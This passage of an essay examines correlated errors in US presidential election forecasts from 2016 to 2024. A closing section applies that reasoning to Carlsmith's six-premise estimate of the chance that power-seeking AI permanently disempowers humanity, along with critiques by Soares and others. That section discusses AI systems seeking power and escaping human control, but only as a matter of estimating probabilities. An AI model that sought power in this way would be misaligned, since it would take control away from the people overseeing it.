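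The result is the same false precision as in an average of polls that share an error. For example, if ten states' estimates each had a typical error of 3 points, their average would have a typical error of 0.95 points with independent errors, but 2.2 points with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors. The early-vote estimates also agreed with the polls, and Gelman wrote that this agreement had given him and Kremp a false feeling of near-certainty.

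A commenter under his post suspected instead that modellers leave out a large shared bias because, with an error of about 5 points for the whole polling process, a forecast would be little more informative than a layperson's guess. That may be unfair to some of the modellers, but forecasters are tempted to understate shared error, since admitting to a large one leaves them with less to offer readers.

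### A larger error in Princeton's formula

The table applies Princeton's formula to a wider range of shared errors, both for the Meta-Margin Wang published two days before the election and for his final one.

| Assumed shared error | Source of the figure | Clinton's chance with a lead of 2.6 | Clinton's chance with a lead of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Princeton's headline forecast | 99% | 99% |
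| 1.1 points | Wang's revision of 6 November | 95% | 93% |
| 1.5 points | State polls, 2000 to 2012 | 91% | 88% |
| 2 points | Wang's choice for 2020 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 points | Princeton's allowance earlier in 2016 | 78% | 74% |
| 4 points | Wang's figure for FiveThirtyEight | 72% | 69% |

Wang himself got a different result when he recalculated Clinton's chances. In a letter to a New York Times reporter before the 2020 election, posted on the Princeton Election Consortium site, he wrote that a 2-point error would have given her a 68 percent chance in 2016, which he thought was about right. By his formula, however, a 2-point error gives 82 or 86 percent.

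Four years after the election, Wang almost certainly mistook the polling error for the lead, which would explain the discrepancy. His introduction to the letter gives the 2016 Meta-Margin as 1.1 points, and the formula does yield 69 percent for a lead of 1.1 and an error of 2. But his final projections from election day list a Meta-Margin of 2.2 and a polling error of 1.1, and those numbers reproduce the 93 percent he published with them. Because 1.1 is half of 2.2, using it as the lead has the same effect as doubling the error. With a lead of 2.2, the 68 percent that seemed right to him therefore requires a shared error of about 4 points, the figure he had attributed to FiveThirtyEight.

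Assuming a 2-point shared error would have fixed only part of Wang's forecast. It would have raised Trump's chance from 1 percent to 18, still well short of FiveThirtyEight's 29. To get near 29 percent, Wang would have had to assume a shared error larger than any in the AAPOR table, including the one in 2016. He was right before the vote that an across-the-board error of 5 points had no precedent, but the record of past polling errors should also have kept him from assuming one as small as 0.5 points.

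### Fifty-one results from one election

The forecasters also published probabilities for individual states, which seem to offer a fairer test than a single winner. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* found that Princeton, despite its misplaced confidence, called the most states correctly, with 46 and the District of Columbia. FiveThirtyEight and nearly all the others got 45 states right. Princeton's extra state was North Carolina, but that depends on which of its forecasts one grades. Wang's automatic snapshot apparently had Trump ahead there, while his final map, for which he averaged the state's polls over a longer period, had Clinton ahead by 1 point.

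The Brier score takes a forecaster's confidence into account, whereas a count of correct calls treats a 51 percent chance and a 99 percent chance alike. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave Clinton a 99 percent chance in a state she lost scores 0.98 there, one who gave her 75 percent scores 0.56, and a perfect forecast scores 0. FiveThirtyEight had the best average score across the states. The New York Times also did relatively well, as did PollSavvy, a forecast by a 16-year-old and his statistics teacher. HuffPost and Daily Kos did worst, because both had been nearly certain that Clinton would win Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan.

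How badly three such misses reflect on a forecast depends on how closely the states are connected. By HuffPost's state figures, if the three results were independent, Trump's chance of winning all of them would be

0.007 × 0.006 × 0.008 = 0.00000034

or about one in three million. If a single shared error decided all three, the chance would be 0.6 percent, or one in 167. Someone who counts the misses as three separate failures will think the forecast almost impossible to defend, while someone who counts them as one will merely think it very poor.

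The same applies to all 51 results, which by the formula of Grimmer and colleagues may carry only as much information as a handful of independent ones. BuzzFeed News noticed that even the best forecasts of 2016 had worse Brier scores than any of the high-profile forecasts of 2012. Everyone's score worsened because the shared error was larger in 2016 and hit states that had looked safe for Clinton, not because forecasters had all become less skilled.

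In *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*, a post on the technology blog of the clothing company Stitch Fix, Greg Novak tried to measure how strongly the results favoured FiveThirtyEight over Princeton. He first counted only the wrongly called states, treating them as independent, and got odds of about 3 to 1. He considered this a weak test because, when state errors are correlated, neither a large number of misses nor none at all would be surprising. He then compared the probabilities the two sites had given the actual winner, and got 18 to 1. He used 18 percent as FiveThirtyEight's figure for Trump, but the site had published 28 or 29 percent, which makes the odds about 29 to 1. If Princeton had used its revised 93 percent for Clinton, the odds would be about 4 to 1, and with a 2-point error they would be less than 2 to 1. So even the stronger test's result mainly reflects one badly chosen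 number and is little evidence about the rest of Princeton's method.

On the single question of who would become president, the score only ranks forecasts by how little they favoured Clinton. Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016) lists 0.56 as the best final score among the forecasts it compared. That score came from a crowd on the site Good Judgment Open and corresponds to a 75 percent chance for Clinton. Scott Adams, who had given Trump a 98 percent chance, would have beaten every forecaster with a nearly perfect 0.0004.

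Good Authority also asked whether the models had favoured Clinton or had simply been too confident. It concluded that overconfidence was the main problem, because HuffPost had the best scores of the group in Arizona and Iowa, both of which Trump won. Those scores are good evidence that HuffPost did not add a bias of its own, but they reveal little about bias in the polls. Trump already led in both states, and a poll that understates a leader's margin still points to the right winner. The article's caution against drawing sweeping conclusions from a few interrelated states applies to this test as well.

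### Biased polls and too little allowance for them

Correcting one fault at a time and rerunning Princeton's formula separates the polls' part of the miss from the forecaster's. If the polls had been exactly right and Wang had kept his assumed error of 0.5 points, the Meta-Margin would have shown Trump ahead by 0.8 points, and the formula would have given Clinton a 10 percent chance. Wang's forecast would have looked very good even though his model still had the same flaw. If the polls had been as wrong as they were but Wang had assumed an error between 1.5 and 4 points, Clinton's chance would have been between 88 percent (at 1.5 points) and 69 percent (at 4 points).

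The bias in the polls therefore explains why every model had the wrong favourite, but not why Princeton gave Trump a 1 percent chance. If Wang had assumed the shared error that state polls typically showed from 2000 to 2012, he would have given Trump 12 percent, and a 3-point miss against Clinton would have had a chance of one in 14 instead of about one in 200. So most of the overconfidence was avoidable with figures available before the vote. Going from 12 percent to FiveThirtyEight's 29 took more judgement, for example about what the unusually large number of undecided voters might do, and one election is not enough to show that 29 was the better number.

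Little of this overconfidence came from treating the states as unrelated. The Princeton and HuffPost forecasts both linked the states, but allowed too little for the chance that all the polls would miss in the same direction. Of the forecasters who explained their forecasts afterwards, only Gelman and Kremp had left out a correlation altogether, in their early-vote update.

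## 2020 and after: how forecasters changed the correlations between states

By 2020 the leading forecasters agreed that state polls could all miss in the same direction, but they still disagreed about how strongly to correlate each state with the others. A simulation of fifty states needs a correlation for each of 1,225 pairs, and FiveThirtyEight and The Economist chose noticeably different values.

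### How The Economist linked the states

Elliott Morris, a data journalist at The Economist, built its 2020 forecast with Gelman and Merlin Heidemanns of Columbia University. *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes how they started from Linzer's model and combined two predictions. One used economic and political conditions, such as income growth and the president's approval rating, and the other used state and national polls.

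To link the states, the forecasters first calculated correlations from past election results and state characteristics such as education. The Economist also lists the share of white voters and how religious and how urban each state is. The forecasters then set every negative correlation to zero and added a constant to the whole matrix.

Adding the same constant to every cell of the correlation matrix amounts to adding a national error that all states share equally. For illustration, suppose the constant is 0.5. After rescaling so that each state's correlation with itself is 1 again, two states that started with a correlation of zero end up at 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, and two that started at 0.8 end up at 1.3/1.5, or 0.87. Similar states remain more closely correlated than dissimilar ones, but every pair is now correlated. The forecasters chose the details so that the simulated national and state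 swings looked reasonable to them.

They used this matrix for changes in opinion and a scaled version of it for polling errors. In the version published that October, *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election*, the support that a state poll is expected to show is

logit(θ) = μ + α + ζ + ξ

where the logit is a transformation that keeps shares between 0 and 100 percent. Here μ is true opinion in the state, α covers known differences between pollsters and methods, and ζ is an extra error particular to that poll. The last term, ξ, is the error shared by all polls of the state. The program draws the ξ of all the states together from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for many quantities at once, so a draw that is too favourable to one candidate in Wisconsin will usually be too favourable in Michigan as well.

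More polls of a state help to determine the sum of μ and ξ, but not how much of it is opinion and how much is error. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, Gelman describes a test in which he and Morris shifted every Pennsylvania poll 4 points towards Joe Biden, the Democratic candidate. The model's estimate for the state moved by only about 3 points, because the model allowed for the possibility that all the Pennsylvania polls were wrong.

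When the forecasters applied the model to the 2016 polls, it still overrated Clinton in the key Midwestern states, though with less certainty than a simple polling average would have produced. Setting the correlations proved harder. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) says there was "nothing like the amount of data available" to estimate the correlation matrix from data alone. Some of the forecasters' first choices were flawed. They noticed this from implausible ranges only after the forecast was public, and they had to relaunch it with an explanation. Silver had also said that the chance they gave Biden of winning the popular vote looked too high. They decided he was right and revised the model in August.

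### New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Alaska

In October 2020 a reader pointed Gelman to a file of 40,000 simulated elections on FiveThirtyEight's website. He could now select the simulations in which Trump won a particular state and see how Trump did in other states. The table shows four of the pairs of states he reports in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*.

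| First state | Second state | Trump's chance in the second if he loses the first | If he wins the first | Correlation of his vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | 6% | 61% | 0.81 |
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 13% | 39% | 0.43 |
| New Jersey | Alaska | 80% | 58% | 0.03 |
| Washington | Mississippi | 90% | 31% | −0.42 |

Gelman found the first row sensible but thought the second far too weak, because New Jersey was safely Democratic and neighbouring Pennsylvania was a swing state. If Trump won New Jersey, it would probably mean that the polls had failed badly or opinion had swung sharply, and either would make him a strong favourite in Pennsylvania.

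The correlation of 0.43 does not fully explain the 39 percent. FiveThirtyEight expected Trump to get about 40 percent of the vote in New Jersey and 47 percent in Pennsylvania. A 10-point gain in New Jersey should come with a gain of about 0.43 × 10 = 4.3 points in Pennsylvania, enough to put him slightly ahead there. The two states moved together in ordinary simulations, but much less in extreme ones.

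The last two rows are stranger, since winning a Democratic stronghold made Trump less likely to win a Republican one. Chance variation between simulations cannot explain the Alaska result, because Trump won New Jersey in about 400 of them (1 percent), enough to estimate 58 percent to within about 5 points. Adam Pearce compared all the pairs of states in both forecasts, and FlowingData's *comparing correlation in the fivethirtyeight and economist election forecasts* (2020) summarises his findings. The forecasts mostly agreed outside two clusters, one including California and Washington and the other including Louisiana and Mississippi, where FiveThirtyEight's correlations fell below zero. FiveThirtyEight's correlations were higher for some other pairs. It put Hawaii's correlation with Washington and Oregon at about 0.7, compared with 0.2 in The Economist's forecast.

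### Long tails and negative correlations

Gelman first suspected that FiveThirtyEight had added independent long-tailed errors to the states, which are usually small but occasionally very large. In an invented example, Trump trails by 20 points in a safe state and by 5 in a swing state. The states share an error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each also has its own error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Trump can hardly win the safe state without a very large shared error, which would help him equally in the swing state. If he wins the safe state, his chance of winning the swing state therefore rises from 20 percent to more than 99 percent.

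If each state's separate error has a 2 percent chance of being a fluke with a standard deviation of 15 points, Trump's chance in the swing state is still about 20 percent, and the correlation between the states falls only from 0.74 to 0.65. But he becomes about eight times as likely to win the safe state, and 87 percent of those wins involve a fluke there, from which a forecaster can learn little about other states. If he wins the safe state, his chance in the swing state is therefore only 43 percent. A forecaster who checked only the correlation could easily miss this change.

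Independent errors add to each state's variance without changing how the states vary together, so they can push a correlation towards zero but not below it. Gelman therefore concluded that long tails were only part of the explanation, and that the underlying correlations were also too low.

One way to get a negative correlation is to simulate a change in who supports each party. Suppose such a change moves two states in opposite directions with a standard deviation of 3 points, while a national error and each state's own error both have one of 2 points. The correlation between the two states is

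(2² − 3²)/(2² + 3² + 2²) = −0.29

With a national error of 4 points instead, the correlation would be (4² − 3²)/(4² + 3² + 2²), or +0.24. FiveThirtyEight had not published its code, so Gelman could not tell where its negative correlations came from. He guessed that its staff had correlated a set of state characteristics without considering what made the forecast uncertain. A nationwide polling failure or late swing would probably move even states as different as Mississippi and Washington the same way.

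Silver replied that the correlations came from microdata (data on individual people) and that Gelman's complaints were "more debatable than wrong". A reader offered a better defence, that a huge upset in one state may be so far beyond any plausible national swing that something specific to that state is the more likely cause. Gelman also acknowledged that polling errors could be negatively correlated, since in 2016 they had favoured Clinton in some states and Trump in others. But neither point explains why a Trump win in New Jersey should lower his chance in Alaska. Large numbers of voters switching parties in both directions might explain it, but about 49 million people had already voted by then.

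Trump did not need New Jersey or Washington, so these pairs mattered little in themselves. But low correlations can also make a forecast's state ranges too wide. When correlations are low, more state errors cancel in the national average, so each state needs a larger error to produce the same national uncertainty. With fifty states of equal size, a national error of 3 points requires an error of about 3.5 points in each state if the average correlation is 0.75, but 5.4 if it is 0.3. Gelman had made this argument in August, in *problem of between state correlations* (2020), and added, "I don't think we did this perfectly either!" That month FiveThirtyEight's 95 percent range for Florida ran from Biden ahead by 18 points to Trump ahead by 14, as he recalls in *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024). The Economist's ran from Biden ahead by 16 to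 Trump ahead by 6. Trump won Florida by about 3 points, within both ranges.

### Gelman's objections to his own forecast

Gelman published his concerns about The Economist's forecast a few days after he criticized FiveThirtyEight's. At the time, The Economist's forecast gave Biden a 95 percent chance of winning the Electoral College and a more than 99 percent chance of winning the popular vote.

Gelman thought the tails of the forecast's error distribution might be too thin. The 95 percent range for Biden's share of the two-party vote was 51.5 to 57.5, which put a tie about three standard deviations from the centre. Biden's chance of falling below 50 percent would be about 0.1 percent under a bell curve and 2 percent under a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The forecasters had tried the t-distribution in the summer, when Biden's chance of winning was about 85 percent, but kept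 the bell curve because the choice made little difference then. Gelman now wished they had chosen the t-distribution, although he expected it to change the full model by less than this comparison suggests.

The state ranges also looked suspiciously similar in width. Hawaii and Vermont had few polls, yet their ranges were about as narrow as those for Pennsylvania and Florida. The forecasters had only one poll of South Dakota but gave Trump more than a 99 percent chance there, because they also relied on national polls and on how the state had voted relative to others in the past. FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 6 percent chance in the state. Gelman thought FiveThirtyEight was ignoring useful information, but he was not sure that his own ranges were wide enough.

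He had described a related fault in *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast*. When the forecasters tested the model on past elections, they had checked the electoral vote and the winners of certain swing states, but not the margins in states like Hawaii or Wyoming. He did not plan to fix this before November because it would hardly affect the national forecast. The model also gave all the electors of Maine and Nebraska to the statewide winner, which he considered a minor flaw.

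These objections are the opposite of his criticism of FiveThirtyEight, whose forecast he thought had tails that were too long and state ranges that were too wide. Both teams allowed for dependence between states, but either could have misjudged its strength.

### The polls miss again in 2020

Biden won with 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232, but the polls missed by more than they had in 2016. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found that polls from the last two weeks overstated Biden's lead by 3.9 points nationally and 4.3 points in the states. The national polls had their largest average error in 40 years.

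The usual explanations for the 2016 polling error did not explain the error in 2020. Only 4 percent of respondents in late state polls named neither Biden nor Trump, and voters who decided in the final week split evenly between them. Of the state polls that disclosed their adjustments, 92 percent corrected for education, a known source of shared error, yet the shared error grew. The task force thought that people who declined to answer polls accounted for at least some of the error, but it could not identify the cause without knowing how those people voted.

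In 2020, polls overstated Biden's lead by an average of 5.3 points in states that Trump had won comfortably in 2016 and by 3.5 points in states that Clinton had won comfortably. This supports Gelman's view that a large polling failure would move Mississippi and Washington in the same direction, although the evidence comes from only one election.

The Economist's final forecast gave Biden a 97 percent chance and a range of 259 to 415 electoral votes, which included the result. In *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, Gelman and Morris (2020) found that their predictions of state vote shares were off by about 2.5 points on average, or about 5 points in the margin between the candidates. Most results still fell inside the 95 percent ranges, but they called this "a matter of luck". All fifty states would have been inside if Biden had done slightly better,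 and many would have been outside if he had done slightly worse. As in 2016, the state results were not independent tests of the forecast, so good coverage in one year is weak evidence that the ranges are the right width.

Gelman and Morris thought they had partly failed, because they had only widened their ranges to allow for biased polls and had not corrected the bias. They noticed that some errors were in the same places as in 2016. Except in Illinois and Hawaii, adding 2 points to Clinton's 2016 vote share in every state would have predicted Biden's results about as well as their whole analysis of the polls.

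### A smaller error in 2024

In 2024 Trump beat Kamala Harris, and polls understated his support for a third time. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, report that state polls were off by 3.0 points on average, their best result since 1944. The average error was still 2.6 points when errors in opposite directions were allowed to cancel, so most of the error was shared. The polls erred in Harris's favour in all seven swing states, by amounts ranging from 0.6 points in Georgia to 3.3 in Arizona, and Trump won all seven.

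Split Ticket's *2024 Showed The Value Of Polling* (2024) notes that a sweep by either candidate had always been within the polls' margin of error. The chance of a sweep depends heavily on how correlated the polling errors are between states. By the task force's averages, Trump led in Arizona, Georgia, North Carolina and Nevada by 0.6 to 2.3 points, Pennsylvania was tied, and Harris led in Wisconsin and Michigan by 1 point or less. If the error in each state's lead has a standard deviation of 4 points and the errors are independent, Trump would sweep the seven states 1.4 percent of the time and Harris 0.3 percent. With a correlation of 0.75, Trump would sweep 24 percent of the time and Harris 15 percent, for a combined chance of about two in five.

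The polls also agreed with one another more than before. In a typical battleground state, their standard deviation was 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Pasek and colleagues attributed the agreement mainly to similar methods, such as weighting by respondents' past votes, and found no sign that pollsters had altered results to match their competitors. They warned that similar methods can also amplify shared blind spots. A forecaster who estimated the polls' error from their spread, as Wang had in 2016, would have become more confident even though the shared error might not have shrunk.

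### Estimating correlations from seven elections

Pasek and colleagues recalculated polling errors for every presidential election since 2000 using the same rules. The table's last column gives the typical shared error a forecaster could have calculated from the earlier elections in that series.

| Election | Shared error in state polls | Typical shared error in earlier elections |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
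| 2020 | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 2024 | 2.6 points | 2.4 points |

In both 2016 and 2020, the error was at least twice what the record suggested. For 2020, Wang assumed a shared error of 2 points, which matched the record almost exactly but was only half the error that occurred.

Individual correlations are harder to estimate. If the polling errors of two states had a correlation of 0.5 over seven elections, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.9. Calculating the whole matrix from those elections would not help, because they contain at most six independent patterns of error once each state's average is subtracted. The matrix would rule out every combination of errors that those six patterns could not produce.

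Forecasters therefore have to add assumptions, for example that demographically similar states have similar errors. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) tests the effects of such assumptions in a Bayesian election model, using the 2016 race as it stood two weeks before the vote. When the researchers added an expected industry-wide polling bias to the model, its estimates moved more in some states than in others, and the response differed depending on which party the bias favoured. They considered this undesirable because the model had no information about the actual polling error and its response depended on the structure of its prior assumptions.

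Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) studied how states moved together during the 2024 campaign instead of relying on past elections, using polls, economic data and prediction-market prices. Two underlying factors accounted for most of the variation, and ignoring the correlations could shift a candidate's win probability by more than 10 percentage points. A campaign provides many more observations than past elections do, but, as with the history of Wang's Meta-Margin, forecasters cannot use them to detect a polling error that stays constant throughout the campaign.

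Even the size of the shared error remains uncertain. Over all seven elections the typical shared error is 2.4 points, but if the errors follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5. A candidate who leads by 5 points and can lose only through a shared error would have a 99.9 percent chance of winning if the true value is 1.6, and an 84 percent chance if it is 5. Treating 2.4 as exact gives 98 percent, while a t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which allows for having only seven observations, gives 96 percent.

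That calculation assumes that the errors in different elections are unrelated. The errors in the last three presidential elections all favoured the Democrat, and Trump was on the ballot each time, while the errors in the 2018 and 2022 midterms were small. The run could be chance, since three errors would all fall in the same direction one time in four if each direction were equally likely. Pasek and colleagues could not say whether it would continue without Trump. If the three errors had one lasting cause, the record contains fewer than seven independent observations, and the forecaster knows even less about the shared error than the t-distribution allows for.

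## 2016 to 2026: applying the two cases to estimates of AI catastrophe

Yudkowsky writes mainly about AI, and his complaint about Silver's six stages became an argument about AI risk. There are no past cases to count when estimating the chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity or permanently take power from it, so some forecasters estimate that chance in stages. Their critics reply that Silver did the same with Trump.

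### Carlsmith's six premises

The main estimate in this dispute comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict how gaining power would help them. He estimates the probability that humanity will permanently lose control to such systems by 2070, and that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of civilisation's possible futures.

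| Premise | What it claims | Chance if the earlier premises hold | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
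| High-impact failure | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but he did not give new figures for the separate premises.

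Unlike Silver, Carlsmith stated explicitly that the probability of each later premise was conditional on the earlier ones. His comments show that he took these conditions into account. He wrote that the chance of a high-impact failure "goes up a lot" once incentives are strong and alignment is hard, and his 65 percent estimate already includes that increase.

By giving conditional figures, he also committed himself to later forecasts, as Silver would have if he had given them. If the timelines and incentives premises came true and nothing else changed, his original numbers would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. That would rise to 25 percent if alignment also proved difficult, and to 38 percent after a trillion-dollar failure.

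Carlsmith cited both Yudkowsky's post on the multiple-stage fallacy and Kaufman's reply. He listed the same three dangers as Yudkowsky and accepted that one of them applied to his report, which left out alternative routes to catastrophe. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. His 5 percent was therefore a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that his report left out. But he also warned that estimating the probability of the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen.

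As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. He did not think this removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

Carlsmith also tried low and high values for all six premises, and the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. The changes to each premise are smaller than that range may suggest. His premises average 61 percent, while an average of 46 percent gives 1 percent overall and an average of 86 percent gives 40 percent.

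### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, praised Carlsmith's report but thought its estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the three premises of the short version probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He linked to Silver's article on Trump as the original example of the fallacy and suspected that Carlsmith had made the same mistake.

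Soares expressed Yudkowsky's point about moderate probabilities as a formula. If people assign about 50 percent to every step because they want to look reasonably uncertain, a chain of n steps gives a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. That is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4 percent, and Soares worried that the estimate mostly reflected the multi-step format.

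Carlsmith's figures fit this description only loosely. They range from 40 to 95 percent, and halving the number of premises did not move his total towards 12.5 percent. But this is weak evidence in his favour, because he wrote the short version after the long one and tried to keep them consistent.

Soares ran the same test on himself. He assigned off-the-cuff probabilities to all six premises (85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent) and got 69 percent, 8 points below his estimate using three premises. He took the drop as a sign that he too had not corrected enough for the fallacy. The result also suggests that the number of steps matters little when a forecaster is willing to assign probabilities of 95 and 100 percent.

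He also argued that a world that has already passed one or two surprising stages probably contains some underlying force that makes the remaining stages likely too, and he thought Silver had missed such a force in Trump's case. Carlsmith agreed with the principle, and his reasoning matches the calculation for the strong or weak candidate. If Trump's chances really depended on whether he was an effective campaigner, Carlsmith wrote, a good forecaster should make that a premise and estimate how likely it is, while leaving room for Trump to win without being one.

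But Carlsmith did not think every list of steps has such a force behind it. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A forecaster should estimate the probability of each part and multiply them. He thought arguments differ in how many separate things they require, so forecasters have to judge each case. He thought the argument about AI required at least three: that advanced AI arrives, that making it safe is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it.

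Soares had one more complaint. Carlsmith had also restated his argument in positive terms, as a list of ways in which things could turn out well. In that version any one item is enough for survival, so probabilities near 50 percent push survival up to 63/64, just as they push catastrophe down to 1/64 in the original. Soares wanted to see a list of things that must all go right. Purely as an illustration, he suggested that humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. At 50, 75 and 60 percent, survival comes out at

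0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5 percent

Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether humanity needs all three, and he saw some chance of survival without all of them. If that chance were 30 percent, for instance, the total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30, or 46 percent, about double the original 22.5 percent. The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a concern similar to Soares's in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that Carlsmith had framed the task as avoiding a catastrophe, and that it might be better to ask how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. He thought Carlsmith's framing could bias Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards low estimates.

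### One cause behind three premises

Carlsmith's figures can illustrate how much a neglected common cause would matter. Suppose that the premises on alignment difficulty, high-impact failure and disempowerment all depend on how hard it is to align AI systems with human intentions, which is unknown. Suppose also that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that the three premises are independent once we know which. The probabilities for each scenario are invented, but they average to Carlsmith's.

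| Premise | Hard world | Easy world | Average | Chance if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 70% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| High-impact failure | 90% | 40% | 65% | 84% |
| Disempowerment | 70% | 10% | 40% | 66% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or 10.4 percent. The correct chance that all three hold is

0.5 × (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70) + 0.5 × (0.10 × 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.2225

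or about 22 percent. The other three premises multiply to 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.494, so the chance of catastrophe rises from 5.1 percent to 11.0. As with Trump, almost all of it comes from one of the two cases. If alignment proves difficult, the chance that the world is hard goes from 50 percent to 87.5, and after a high-impact failure it is 94 percent.

The size of the increase depends on how different the two worlds are. If the three premises have probabilities of 50, 70 and 50 percent in the hard world and 30, 60 and 30 percent in the easy one, the averages are the same but the total is only 5.7 percent. With the averages fixed, dependence among these three premises could raise the total to at most about 20 percent.

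The calculation assumes that someone estimates each premise separately, arrives at 40, 65 and 40 percent, and multiplies the three figures. Carlsmith, however, gave 65 percent for high-impact failure on the assumption that alignment had already proved difficult. If his figures are the conditional probabilities he meant them to be, they already account for the dependence between premises, and adjusting for it again would count it twice.

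If the hard world instead has chances of 70, 70 and 42 percent, and the easy one 10, 30 and 10 percent, the conditional chances match Carlsmith's 40, 65 and 40 percent, and the total is about 5 percent. The averages across the two worlds are 40, 50 and 26 percent. A forecaster who neglected the dependence would have multiplied those averages and reported 2.6 percent, so Carlsmith's 5 percent would be the corrected number.

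Whether Carlsmith raised his later figures enough is an open question, and he had doubts about one of them himself. Soares argued that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking about revising the disempowerment premise to reflect more correlation between those outcomes. Raising that premise alone from 40 to 80 percent would bring his overall estimate to 10 percent. This correlation may or may not have contributed to the change in his estimate in 2022.

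The same premise resembles the endgame in Silver's list, which Trump could reach only by beating party leaders first. Carlsmith's 40 percent leaves a 60 percent chance that people contain the AI systems after a trillion-dollar failure. But he expected a good number of smaller warnings before any failure that large, so governments and companies would already have responded inadequately to those. Their earlier responses are evidence about how they would respond to the larger failure.

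The strength of the evidence depends on whether large disasters change behaviour in ways that small ones do not. Soares pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, a ten-trillion-dollar warning, and predicted that governments would not even ban the riskiest virus research afterwards. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted that countries reacted strongly to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He expected research bans and intense international coordination if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone regained control.

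Alignment difficulty is only one possible common cause. Carlsmith listed a fast or concentrated jump in AI capabilities, general incompetence in how civilisation responds, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. Another is whether AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power. If they would not, the premises on alignment difficulty, high-impact failure and disempowerment all become less likely. This question is not settled. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to recent theorems on which arguments for such a tendency draw. Carlsmith doubted, however, that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. These could be separate uncertainties, and a forecaster who treated every uncertainty as correlated with the others would overcorrect.

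Soares's figures are higher than Carlsmith's on all six premises, as one would expect if a single underlying view shaped all of his answers. But dependence cannot explain most of the gap between their estimates. Even the strongest possible link among the three middle premises would raise Carlsmith's 5 percent only to 20 percent, compared with Soares's 69 percent. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about AI, because Soares expected dangerous systems sooner, thought the technical problem was harder, and had less faith in society's response.

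### Other forecasters and the same method

Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned his own probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent. He then decided that his probability for high-impact failure was too low and raised his overall estimate to about 4 percent. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith to his own greater optimism about possible remedies, and considered it tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

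In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, estimated probabilities for the same premises. Their combined figures were higher than Carlsmith's for timelines (80 percent), incentives (90) and alignment difficulty (58), but much lower for high-impact failure (25), disempowerment (5) and catastrophe (40). Unlike Soares, they did not differ from Carlsmith in the same direction on every premise. Their six figures multiply to 0.2 percent, but their combined estimate for all the premises together was 1 percent, five times as high.

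That gap looks like an example of the fallacy, because multiplication gave a lower answer than judgement. The evidence is not clean, though, because the figures are group medians. The forecaster with the median estimate for disempowerment may not have the median estimate for anything else, so the product of several medians can differ from the median of everyone's products even if each forecaster is consistent. It is also unclear from the gap which number is better, since a forecaster who gives a direct estimate can overlook how many things have to happen, as Carlsmith warned.

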